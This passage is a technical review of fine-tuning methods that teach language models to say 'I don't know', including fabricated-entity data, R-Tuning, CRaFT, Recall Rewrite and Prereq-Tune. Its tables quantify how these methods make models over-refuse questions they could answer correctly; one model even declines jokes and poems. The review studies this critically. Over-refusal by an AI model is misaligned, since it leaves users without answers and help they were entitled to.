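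This dilemma applies only to the names. A developer can remove the quotation marks, use the same templates for real and fabricated questions, and draw both from one source without making any fabricated name more realistic. To find the best level of realism for the names, the developer could train several copies of a model, each on more realistic fake names than the last, keep the real questions the same, and test each copy on questions about rare real entities. As the cues disappear, missed abstentions on facts the model lacks should fall, but over-refusal on facts it has may rise.

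## Over-refusal when similar questions get opposite labels

A developer can avoid having to invent realistic names by asking the model real questions and labelling the ones it gets wrong "I don't know", as Gekhman and colleagues did in one variant of their experiment. The resulting data includes facts about real entities that the model doesn't know, which fabricated data leaves out. But two nearly identical questions can get opposite labels, which may teach the model to refuse both.

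### Labels from the model's own mistakes

*R-Tuning* was an early version of this approach. The researchers asked a pretrained model each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. In the main version, the training target always includes the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. This version therefore also trains the model on facts it doesn't know, though only for one epoch. In a variant, the expression of uncertainty replaces the answer.

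The researchers trained three models on half the subject areas in two datasets and tested them on both halves. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when the correct answers come first. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. With LLaMA-13B on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, R-Tuning scored 68.9 against 51.9 for ordinary fine-tuning on subjects seen in training, and 77.4 against 67.4 on new ones.

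The models had evidently learned something about which of their answers were likely to be wrong. But average precision depends only on how answers are ranked, so a model could score perfectly and still refuse most of the questions it would get right. The paper's accuracy figures don't measure over-refusal either, because they cover only the questions the model answered.

Labeling a question from a single answer also mislabels lucky guesses and unlucky misses. In another variant, the researchers asked each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure, without checking whether any answers were correct. This variant scored higher than the main version in 8 of 12 comparisons, so inconsistency seems to be about as good a basis for the label as a single wrong answer.

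### Two conflicts in the labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues examine why labelling questions by correctness causes over-refusal in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2025). They cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which such training cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. They attribute the over-refusal to two conflicts in the labels and propose a method, CRaFT, to reduce both.

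One conflict arises between similar questions. Suppose a model answers "Chicago" when asked which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in, and gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. The first question keeps its answer and the second gets "I don't know", although the model represents them almost identically. Training it to refuse one will tend to make it refuse the other. To measure how common this is, the researchers calculated

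conflict rate = (1/|D<sub>IDK</sub>|) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[max<sub>j</sub> cos(r<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>j</sub>) > τ]

where D<sub>IDK</sub> is the set of questions labelled "I don't know", *i* runs over that set, *j* runs over the questions that keep their answers, and r is the model's internal representation of a question. The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of refused questions that have at least one close neighbour with the opposite label. It remained significant even with a similarity threshold τ of 0.97.

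CRaFT addresses this by using the model's certainty as well as its correctness. If a model gives the right option a probability of 51% and a wrong one 49%, a shift of two points makes its answer wrong but leaves it just as uncertain. The probability of the right answer changes smoothly and only the label jumps, although the extended version of *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes such flips to jumps in that probability. A single cut-off for certainty would have the same problem. CRaFT probably reduces the conflict because it keeps only the most certain correct answers and the least certain wrong ones, which leaves a gap between the two groups.

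The other conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. The researchers give the example of a model that is asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United" and at first answers one. During training it starts to give the right answer, three, but the target is still "I don't know".

To look for such changes, they trained a copy of the model on questions it already answered well, then retested it on the rest. On MMLU, the score rose for 69% of the questions that had scored below one half. This figure overstates the problem because it includes any rise, however small, and random shifts alone would raise about half the scores. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, the share was 12% to 23%, based on counts in the extended version.

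CRaFT then selects the training data as follows:

1. Estimate correctness and certainty for every question. For open questions, this means sampling ten answers and calculating the share that are right and how similar they are to one another.
2. Train a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions it knows best, and measure correctness again.
3. Among questions below the correctness cut-off, keep only those on which the copy did worse than the original.
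4. Use the most certain of the questions above the cut-off as examples to answer, and the least certain of those kept in step 3 as examples to refuse.

Taken literally, step 3 also discards every open question that the model got wrong all ten times, because the question's score can't fall any further. Those questions seem the safest to label "I don't know".

### Fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones

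The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with refusals calculated as the remainder.

| Training | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA refused | MMLU correct | MMLU wrong | MMLU refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0% |
| True answers only | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% | 69.5% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Refusals chosen by correctness | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
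| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |

CRaFT's purpose was to reduce over-refusal, yet it gave fewer correct answers than the older method in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four datasets. It did usually give fewer wrong answers too. Zhu and colleagues judge the balance with a score that simplifies to

score = *c* − *w* · (*c*<sub>0</sub>/*w*<sub>0</sub>)

where *c* and *w* are the shares of correct and wrong answers after training, and *c*<sub>0</sub> and *w*<sub>0</sub> are the shares before. On MMLU, each wrong answer therefore costs as much as two correct ones are worth, and CRaFT leads the older method by 34.0 to 20.4. If a wrong answer cost only as much as a correct one is worth, its lead would shrink from 13.6 points to 1.4. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries on which the same model was originally right 40% of the time, a wrong answer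 costs only two-thirds of a correct one. The penalty depends on how good the model was to begin with, which has little to do with how much harm its errors cause.

Only some of the lost correct answers are over-refusals. Training on true answers alone also lowered TriviaQA accuracy, from 66.8% to 55.0%, perhaps partly because some of those answers were facts the model did not know. Both refusal methods also used four "I don't know" examples for every answered one, which probably encouraged refusal no matter how well the researchers chose the questions.

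### Does fabricated data avoid the conflict?

Suppose the developer replaces the Rockford question with one about "Bergadena International Airport". The "I don't know" label is now right for every model, and the unfamiliar name helps the model distinguish the question from the one about O'Hare. The label also stays right throughout training, because practice on known facts can't reveal the location of an airport that doesn't exist. Fabricated data therefore largely avoids the second conflict and gives the model fewer contradictory examples of the first kind.

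But users will still ask about Rockford. The model knows a good deal about Chicago and its airports, but it can't learn whether that is enough to answer from a training set of invented and famous airports. The conflict arises because the model represents some questions as similar even though it can answer only some of them. Removing those questions from the training set hides this mismatch without fixing it. The conflict rate for a fabricated training set could be close to zero and still be a poor predictor of how the model will behave. A developer would learn more by comparing the answered training questions with real questions that the model gets wrong.

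CRaFT has a similar weakness because it discards the wrong answers the model is most certain of. If the model always answers that Rockford's airport is in Chicago, CRaFT will probably drop the question. Neither method trains the model much to abstain when it is confidently wrong, as it often is about well-known people.

### When the search results are irrelevant

A model can also respond differently to the same question depending on what accompanies it. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied models that receive search results along with the question. They applied R-Tuning to Qwen 2.5 7B, training it to respond "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer. The table covers only questions that the original model could usually answer without documents, so every refusal in it counts as over-refusal. The correct shares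 are 100% minus the published refusal and error rates.

| Documents supplied | R-Tuning | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| None | After | 55.9% | 33.6% | 10.5% |
| Ten irrelevant | Before | 14.5% | 50.0% | 35.5% |
| Ten irrelevant | After | 13.8% | 18.4% | 67.8% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | Before | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | After | 90.1% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

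Irrelevant documents made the model refuse about a third of these questions before R-Tuning and about two-thirds afterwards. The added refusals almost entirely replaced wrong answers, since the irrelevant documents had already left the model with few correct answers to lose. R-Tuning did more damage without documents, when the model lost 22 correct answers per 100 questions. More than half of that loss came from additional errors, which the refusal rate does not measure.

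Including documents in the training prompts reduced over-refusal. In one version, every training question came with irrelevant documents, and the target was the true answer if the model could already give it and "I don't know" otherwise. Irrelevant documents appeared with both labels, so they no longer predicted refusal. When tested with ten irrelevant documents, this model refused 27.0% of the questions it should have answered and got 57.2% right. But it had also learned to ignore documents, and refused 17.1% of questions even when one document contained the answer.

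This matters for products that search the web, because a search for an obscure real festival may return only irrelevant pages. If the training set pairs such pages only with fabricated festivals, the model could learn to abstain when a search fails, even if it could answer correctly without the search results.

### How refusals spread to related concepts

Abstention training should carry over to related questions the model should also refuse, without making it refuse those it should answer. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, built a benchmark called SELECT to measure both. They took 394 ordinary concepts from a public, hierarchical knowledge graph and made models refuse to discuss one concept at a time. A model that refuses questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, a descendant of the concept, but should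 still answer questions about oceans, a sibling, and bodies of water in general, an ancestor.

They compared two kinds of prompt, supervised fine-tuning with and without preference training afterwards, and a method that changes the model's internal activity as it runs. The table shows average results for the four open models on which they tried every method.

| Method | Target concept refused | Descendants refused (wanted) | Siblings and ancestors refused (unwanted) |
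|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 78% | 54% | 21% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 92% | 72% | 33% |
| Changing internal activity | 87% | 61% | 14% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 31% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 63% | 46% | 15% |

Supervised fine-tuning spread refusals to descendants most reliably, although its training set included questions about descendants. It also made the models refuse nearly a third of the questions about siblings and ancestors, even though its training set had five ordinary answers for every refusal. The benchmark reports one figure for siblings and ancestors together, so the refusal rate for siblings alone could be higher or lower.

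Unwanted refusals were more common when the target concept was narrower, perhaps because narrow concepts are more like their siblings. They were also more common for combinations of concepts, such as "water bodies in England". After supervised fine-tuning, the models answered only 47.7% of the questions they should have answered about related combinations. A question about where an invented film festival took place is just as narrow, and its siblings are questions about real film festivals.

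The models knew a lot about rivers, so ignorance did not cause these refusals. They could use only the topic to decide when to refuse, whereas a model trained on fabricated entities can also use its lack of information. SELECT therefore shows what could happen if a model learned to associate abstention with the subject of the fabricated questions.

### Answerable questions that look like ones to refuse

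One way to limit the spread is to train the model on contrast examples, which resemble the questions it should refuse but have proper answers. Brahman and colleagues included such examples in *The Art of Saying No* (2024), along with requests that a model should decline for reasons ranging from missing information to safety. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on this collection and tested it on 379 contrast questions.

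| Training added to ordinary conversations | Contrast questions wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| About 10,000 refusals | 31.8% |
| The same refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples | 18.2% |
| The same, with a marker before each reply | 13.3% |

Without contrast examples, the marker showing whether a reply was a refusal or an answer didn't help, and the model wrongly refused 32.9% of the questions. The fine-tuning method may also matter. According to the survey by Wen and colleagues, Brahman and colleagues found that updating all of a model's weights caused over-refusal and loss of general abilities, and that LoRA eased both problems.

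That collection had only one contrast example for every ten refusals, so Jain and colleagues also built a balanced set. They generated about 2,000 questions from news published after the model's training data ended, with refusals as targets, and about 2,000 from earlier news, with answers as targets. Training on the refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate on TriviaQA from almost zero to about 15%. As few as 200 refusals had a noticeable effect. Adding one contrast example for each refusal prevented the increase.

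Training only on refusals about recent news had raised the model's refusal rate from about 40% to 50% on other requests that it should decline. Adding the contrast examples also removed this gain. This is a serious concern for fabricated data, because the aim is for abstention to generalize from invented entities to real ones the model knows nothing about. Badly chosen contrast examples could limit it to invented names.

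Researchers disagree about how well abstention generalizes. Wen and colleagues contrast the claim in *R-Tuning* that refusal is a general skill with a study by Feng and colleagues in which refusal transferred poorly to other subjects and models. Differences in the questions that the models were trained to answer might explain some of this disagreement.

### Pairing invented entities with rare real ones

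The results suggest pairing each fabricated entity with a similar real one that is rare but that the model knows enough about to answer the same question. The question about where the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival took place could be paired with one about Flickerfest, a real short-film festival, with the target "Sydney". If the real festival were famous, like Cannes, the model could fit both examples by abstaining on anything obscure. Finding suitable rare entities would require probing each model again, which would make fabricated data somewhat less convenient.

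Nobody appears to have tested whether giving similar questions opposite labels causes over-refusal. Son and colleagues did not train on their matched prompts, and they removed the difficult cases by keeping only the sets on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended. Microsoft came closer with its trivia questions and bogus versions of them for phi-4, but it did not choose the real questions for their rarity.

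The closest direct evidence comes from questions with false premises. For *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) paid people to write 2,365 such questions and to turn each into a sensible one with as few changes as possible. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became a question about Bill Gates. The researchers trained models to explain what was wrong with the false-premise questions and to answer the sensible ones. The two models in the table have 2.7 billion and 11 billion parameters.

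| Model | Training | Paired questions classified correctly | Ordinary science questions wrongly challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACAW | Pairs only | 87.1% | 12.6% |
| MACAW | Pairs and ordinary questions | 86.7% | 1.4% |
| OPT | Pairs only | 75.3% | 33.2% |
| OPT | Pairs and ordinary questions | 75.0% | 3.5% |

The models still challenged ordinary questions after training on closely matched pairs, perhaps because half of their training questions had false premises. Adding ordinary questions to the training set largely solved this and hardly affected their ability to spot false premises. A developer who pairs Melbourne Screams with Flickerfest should therefore also include plenty of everyday questions. The comparison is imperfect, because these models needed to use knowledge they had, while a model asked about an invented festival has to recognize that it has none.

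Even with ordinary questions added, such a training set would contain no rare festivals whose location the model doesn't know. The model could fit every example by answering whenever a name seems slightly familiar, and it would then guess where those rare festivals are held. Adding some of them with "I don't know" as the target would discourage this. But the model may have trouble telling these festivals apart from Flickerfest, so similar questions would again have opposite labels. A developer could start with a few such examples and add more as long as they prevent enough wrong answers to justify the correct answers lost.

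## Keeping training answers within what the model knows

Abstention examples usually make up a small part of a fine-tuning set. If the ordinary answers in the rest of the set contain facts the model doesn't know, the model practises making unsupported claims, however carefully the developer chose the questions it should decline. *Stick to What You Know* tests removing such facts from the answers. Its main method, Recall Rewrite, doesn't use fabricated entities, but the results are relevant to any training set that does.

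### Removing what the model can't recall

The researchers took 3,468 requests and answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They processed each answer in six steps, using GPT-5 mini for everything except step 3:

1. Split the answer into single claims, and keep all those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. Write five differently worded questions about each remaining claim.
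3. Have the base model answer each question twice.
4. Judge whether each answer implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. Keep the claim if at least two questions got an answer that implies it and no more than two got one that contradicts it.
6. Rewrite the answer without the rejected claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little is left.

For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this removed 8,199 of 39,853 claims that needed knowledge, about a fifth, and turned 302 answers into refusals. The test does not check whether a claim is true, so it can remove correct ones. One answer correctly put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe, but the base model produced 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined. The rewritten answer keeps the definition of dark matter and drops the figure.

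The test is sometimes wrong. Nine of the ten answers correctly gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the Polish-Lithuanian capital, but the test rejected the claim because the questions also asked for the city and three answers got that wrong. For about 5% of the rejected claims, at least six of the ten answers implied the claim.

It also rejects facts that the model stores but can't retrieve. Calderon and colleagues describe a model that can answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. The models they tested were worse at answering such reversed questions than direct ones, but just as good at picking the right answer from multiple choices. Removing these facts might be a mistake, since Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by training on facts that the model recalled only some of the time.

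### Fewer false claims, and fewer true ones

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen 3 4B on the original answers, one on the rewritten answers, and others on three alternatives. FLAME replaces the answers to factual questions with the base model's own. UNITcut deletes claims that the model assigns a low probability. Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answers and keeps only what Wikipedia supports. The researchers then asked each copy for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other entities, and an automated fact-checker judged the claims. The table's false-claim counts are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

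| Training answers | Biographies declined | True claims | False claims | Descriptions declined | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 6 | 7,882 | 2,900 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 1 | 7,842 | 1,900 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 |

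In the biographies, Recall Rewrite prevented about 7,000 false claims but also lost 2,500 true ones. In the descriptions, it lost more true claims (1,900) than it prevented false ones (about 1,300). UNITcut prevented fewer false claims but lost almost no true ones, so it may suit a general assistant better. On the paper's main measure, which counts every refusal as a fully correct response, Recall Rewrite scores 76.4 on biographies, compared with 34.1 for the original answers. If only the biographies that the models actually wrote are counted, the scores are about 52 and 34.

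Most of the refusals were justified. The model trained on the original answers wrote 248 of the 252 biographies that the Recall Rewrite model declined, and in 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. The 55 refused descriptions were more mixed. The other model described eight of the subjects mostly correctly, including the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of its claims were true.

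The refusals also spread to invented concepts, although nobody had added fabricated entities to the training data. The researchers measured this with UnknownBench, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the share of answerable questions refused (last column) is recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

| Unanswerable questions | Training answers | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions refused |
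|---|---|---|---|---|
| About invented concepts | Original | 43.9% | 79.0% | 11.7% |
| About invented concepts | Recall Rewrite | 66.3% | 71.4% | 26.6% |
| Real queries with an invented noun | Original | 50.7% | 67.7% | 24.2% |
| Real queries with an invented noun | Recall Rewrite | 79.1% | 62.6% | 47.3% |
| With false premises | Original | 56.6% | 83.1% | 11.5% |
| With false premises | Recall Rewrite | 64.1% | 74.0% | 22.5% |

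On invented concepts, the model refused 22 more of every 100 unanswerable questions and 15 more of every 100 answerable ones. On false premises, the increase was larger for the answerable questions. Not all the refusals of answerable questions are over-refusals, because a question counts as answerable if an answer exists, and a model this small will often not know it. Still, an assistant that refused nearly half of the ordinary queries, as in the second test, would be frustrating to use.

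Some refusals had nothing to do with knowledge. On a test of 541 prompts with instructions about format or content, the Recall Rewrite model refused 30, mostly requests for creative writing such as jokes, poems and riddles. It passed 4 of those 30, while the model trained on the original answers passed 20. The two models did equally well on the prompts that the Recall Rewrite model didn't refuse.

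The cause was probably bad labels. Step 6 had produced refusals to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!", and 114 of the 302 refusals had replaced answers that had lost at most a quarter of their knowledge claims. Fabricated entities avoid this fault, but the result is a warning about how far wrongly labelled refusals can spread.

### The same refusals among different answers

In a further experiment, the researchers used the same 302 refusals and the same 1,777 other requests in every training set, but varied the answers to those requests. In one version, the answers kept only knowledge claims that the base model could recall. Another version kept equal numbers of claims it could and couldn't recall, and a third kept only claims it couldn't recall.

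| Known claims in the answers | Biographies declined (of 500) | Claims supported | Descriptions declined (of 500) | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |

Refusals made up about 15% of the examples in every version of the training data, yet the model declined 43% of the biographies after training on one version and less than 1% after another. Replacing half of the unknown claims with known ones added only 9 refusals, but replacing the rest added another 201. The pattern was similar on UnknownBench, where models trained with 0% or 50% known claims refused invented concepts about as often as models trained with hardly any refusals, and less selectively. The 302 training refusals therefore did little to improve how the models handled invented concepts until the other answers contained only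 claims the model knew.

One possible explanation is Kang and colleagues' "blind guess", the default response a model learns for unfamiliar questions. If the ordinary answers are full of claims the model doesn't know, most of its training examples on unfamiliar subjects give confident detail, and 302 refusals are too few to outweigh them. The refusals become almost the only examples of how to respond to an unfamiliar subject if every other answer stays within the model's knowledge.

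The answers also differed in length, averaging 12.6 claims in the 0% version and 16.5 in the 100% version, because unknown claims are rarer. This probably doesn't explain the jump. In a separate experiment with 100 refusals in each training set, a stricter filter cut the answers from 16.5 claims to 13.9, but the number of declined biographies hardly changed (66 and 65). The number of refusals matters too. With all 302 refusals in the training set, the same default filter led to 252 declined biographies. The comparison covers only one model and one source of requests, but the difference between 13 and 214 is too large to dismiss.

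The effect of a set of abstention examples therefore depends on the rest of the training data. Suppose a developer adds 300 questions about invented festivals to an instruction set and finds that the model still makes things up. The developer might blame unrealistic names or too few examples, when the real cause is that the ordinary answers contain facts the model doesn't know. If the developer adds thousands more invented festivals and later removes those unknown facts, an abstention set that had seemed harmless could cause heavy over-refusal. Two abstention sets are comparable only if the rest of the training data is the same, and a developer should measure over-refusal again whenever that data changes.

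A model might recognise fabricated names by their spelling, so its refusals of them may depend less on the surrounding answers than these refusals of real requests did. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with fabricated entities.

### Teaching the facts before the skill

A developer can teach the model unknown facts beforehand instead of removing them from the answers. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* with a method called Prereq-Tune, which works even when all the facts are invented. It uses two LoRA adapters, which can be attached to a model or removed.

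The researchers first train a knowledge adapter on statements about, for example, an invented person called Avery Linwood, with each statement reworded 15 times. They then freeze it and train a skill adapter to write Linwood's biography:

min<sub>Δskill</sub> L(θ + Δ<sub>know</sub> + Δ<sub>skill</sub>)

Here θ stands for the original weights, the Δ's are the adapters, and L is the loss on the biographies. The model already has the facts, so the skill adapter doesn't need to store them and the model gets no practice in making them up. After training, the researchers remove the knowledge adapter, along with the invented facts, and use θ + Δ<sub>skill</sub>. The skill of writing down what the model has stored should now apply to real people.

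To strengthen this skill, the researchers train several knowledge adapters that hold different facts about the same invented people. The correct biography of Linwood gives only a birth year with one adapter attached and only a birthplace with another. The request is identical, so the skill adapter can succeed only by using the facts in the attached knowledge adapter. This wouldn't work with real people, because the model might know the missing facts from pretraining.

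The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on questions about real people and things.

| Training | Biographies, claims correct | Medical descriptions, claims correct | Short questions (PopQA) | Questions needing an intermediate fact (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data, ordinary fine-tuning | 32.7% | 69.9% | 46.4% | 26.0% |
| Same data as Prereq-Tune, no knowledge stage | 15.4% | 64.4% | 45.0% | 10.3% |
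| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 74.4% | 47.9% | 26.2% |

Prereq-Tune used only invented data for the biographies and medical descriptions, and a mix of invented and real data for the questions. Training on the same invented biographies more than halved accuracy when the model learned the facts and the skill together, but raised it by nearly 13 points when the model learned the facts first. The gains on short questions were small. Biographies from Prereq-Tune were shorter, averaging 16.0 claims instead of 20.8, but the method was the most accurate at every length the researchers compared.

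Further tests support the explanation. The researchers made two new knowledge adapters, one describing the invented Mira Telka as an astrophysicist and the other as an architect. When asked about such invented people, the model gave answers that matched the attached adapter about 95% of the time. With no knowledge adapter, it answered 4.0% of questions about the invented training facts correctly, almost the same as a model that had never seen them (3.9%). A model given ordinary fine-tuning on the invented data answered 58.0% correctly. Training one adapter on the statements and questions together lowered PopQA accuracy to 40.7%, so keeping the two stages apart appears essential.

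Liu and colleagues also used the method to teach abstention. For each question, they left the relevant fact out of one version of the knowledge and changed that version's target to "I don't know." The same invented name appeared with an answer in one version and an abstention in another, so the model could not predict the label from the name's spelling. Ordinary fabricated data lacks this contrast because the model never knows anything about the invented entities.

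They compared the result with abstention training in the style of *R-Tuning*, which uses real questions the model gets wrong. On real questions the model knew, correct answers rose from 53.2% to 54.9% and over-refusals fell from 35.5% to 33.6%. On those it didn't know, abstention rose from 85.3% to 85.6%. These improvements are tiny, and refusing a third of known questions is still a serious problem. But the "I don't know" targets all concerned invented facts, while the test questions were real. Abstention learned from fabricated entities can therefore carry over to real questions about as well as abstention learned from a model's own mistakes, at least if the model has first learned facts about those entities. The researchers don't report separate abstention results for rare subjects.

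### Rewriting the examples that teach guessing

Recall Rewrite processes every answer, which would be expensive for a training set with millions of examples. A cheaper approach might be to find the few that do most to encourage or discourage abstention. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, scored each of 64,000 fine-tuning examples with an influence function:

influence(z) = −∇f<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z)

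Here f measures how likely the model is to abstain on 300 questions it should decline, L(*z*) is the loss on example *z*, each ∇ is a gradient with respect to the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive score predicts that giving the example slightly more weight in training would make abstention more likely.

In one low-scoring example, the question is whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?" The original response offers a vague comparison and doesn't address whether the model knows the pieces.

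The researchers selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples. They retrained four models after deleting one group, doubling its weight, or replacing its responses with abstentions. Deleting and reweighting had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Replacing responses with abstentions worked much better. The table shows the results of doing this to the lowest-scoring group, with 1,600 randomly chosen examples for comparison.

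| Model | Recall, original | Recall, random rewritten | Recall, lowest-scoring rewritten | Precision, original | Precision, lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 66.3% | 61.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 63.2% | 74.6% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 49.3% | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 63.3% | 77.0% | 67.7% |

For Gemma, rewriting the highest-scoring group worked better and raised recall to 62.8%. The choice of examples matters, but the gain came with over-refusal. In the largest model, the share of correct decisions about whether to abstain stayed at 70%, so abstentions on questions it should have answered offset the added correct abstentions.

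The gains were also concentrated on the kinds of question used to calculate the scores, mostly questions with no known answer and questions with false premises. The method had no consistent advantage over random rewriting on questions that left out necessary context. These results don't show whether the models would abstain on questions about rare entities, which have answers the models may not know.

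Deletion may have failed because it removed too few examples. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removed up to a quarter of a fine-tuning set of about 25,000 examples. Even then, most behaviours, including telling users that their feelings are valid, persisted about as strongly as after random deletion. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests, which became less common when they removed the examples that seemed to teach it. Such refusals differ from abstention, but the result suggests that a model may learn to decline from a limited set of examples, even if it picks up its general manner from almost any of them.

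A developer who adds fabricated entities to a training set therefore shouldn't leave examples like the one about music untouched. But rewriting them all as abstentions would be crude, because Luo and colleagues did not check whether the models knew the answers they replaced. The recall test from *Stick to What You Know* could supply that check, and it would require probing a few thousand examples instead of the whole set. Nobody seems to have tried combining the test with this rewriting.

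## Whether abstention training improves or distorts calibration

Rewriting the training answers increased over-refusal as well as correct abstention. A rise in abstention can mean that a model has become more likely to abstain in general, or that it has become better at identifying the questions it would get wrong. Training can cause either change without the other.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Training then makes it abstain on 30 of them.

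| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Abstains on 30 at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 60% |
| Abstains on 30, of which 25 would have been wrong | 55 | 15 | 30 | 79% |

The last two rows have the same abstention rate, but random abstention loses 18 correct answers to avoid 12 wrong ones, while selective abstention loses 5 to avoid 25. The extra abstentions that Gekhman and colleagues saw late in training were close to the random case.

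### Confidence and the cost of a mistake

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) · |acc<sub>b</sub> − conf<sub>b</sub>|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group *b*, N is the total, and acc<sub>b</sub> and conf<sub>b</sub> are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, its error is 0.10.

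A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful abstention. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence scores can't help it choose which questions to decline.

Even a model with perfect confidence needs to know how sure is sure enough. Kalai and colleagues propose putting this in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores on average

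p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, evidently a slip) and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it abstains correctly at every stated threshold. Testers can check this by comparing its correct and wrong answers as the threshold changes, without asking it for a confidence figure.

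Training only on fabricated entities and well-known facts can't teach a model where to set its confidence threshold for answering, because every threshold produces the same labels. The model might later decline a real question it has a 70% chance of answering correctly, or answer one it has a 20% chance of getting right.

Models seem to have their own confidence thresholds for abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, given no threshold, tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 38.6%. If its confidence is accurate, this threshold maximizes its expected score when a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses about 0.6, and abstaining earns zero. When given a threshold, the model followed it only partly, giving its own confidence about two-thirds as much weight as the threshold.

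### Common in training, rare in use

Training can also distort confidence by making fabricated things seem more common than they are. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose some feature, such as an odd spelling, is ten times likelier in fabricated names than in real ones, and let π be the share of questions that concern fabricated names. When the model sees the feature, the probability that the name is fabricated is

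P(fabricated | feature) = 10π / (10π + 1 − π)

If half the training questions are fabricated, this is 91%. If 2% of users' questions are, it is about 17%.

Suppose the feature appears in 50% of fabricated names and 5% of real ones. Among 1,000 training questions, it appears in 250 fabricated names and 25 real ones, so a model that abstains whenever it sees the feature is nearly always right to do so. Among 1,000 users' questions, it appears in 10 fabricated names and 49 real ones. If the model could have answered 30 of the 49 questions about real names, the same rule produces 29 correct abstentions and 30 over-refusals.

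The feature is the same as before, and the model may have learned exactly what the training data implied. A test set with the same even mix of real and fabricated names would show no problem. The mix matters less when the evidence is stronger. If a feature were 1,000 times likelier in fabricated names than in real ones, a name with that feature would still have a 95% chance of being fabricated when only 2% of all names are. The danger is greatest for features that rare real names often share, including weak familiarity.

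A developer could put fewer fabricated questions in the training set, or keep the even mix and require stronger evidence before the model abstains. In the example, a name in a user's question is more likely fabricated than real only if the evidence favours fabrication by more than 49 to 1. Given 49-to-1 evidence, a model trained on the even mix would assign a 98% probability to fabrication.

### Measuring whether a model refuses the right questions

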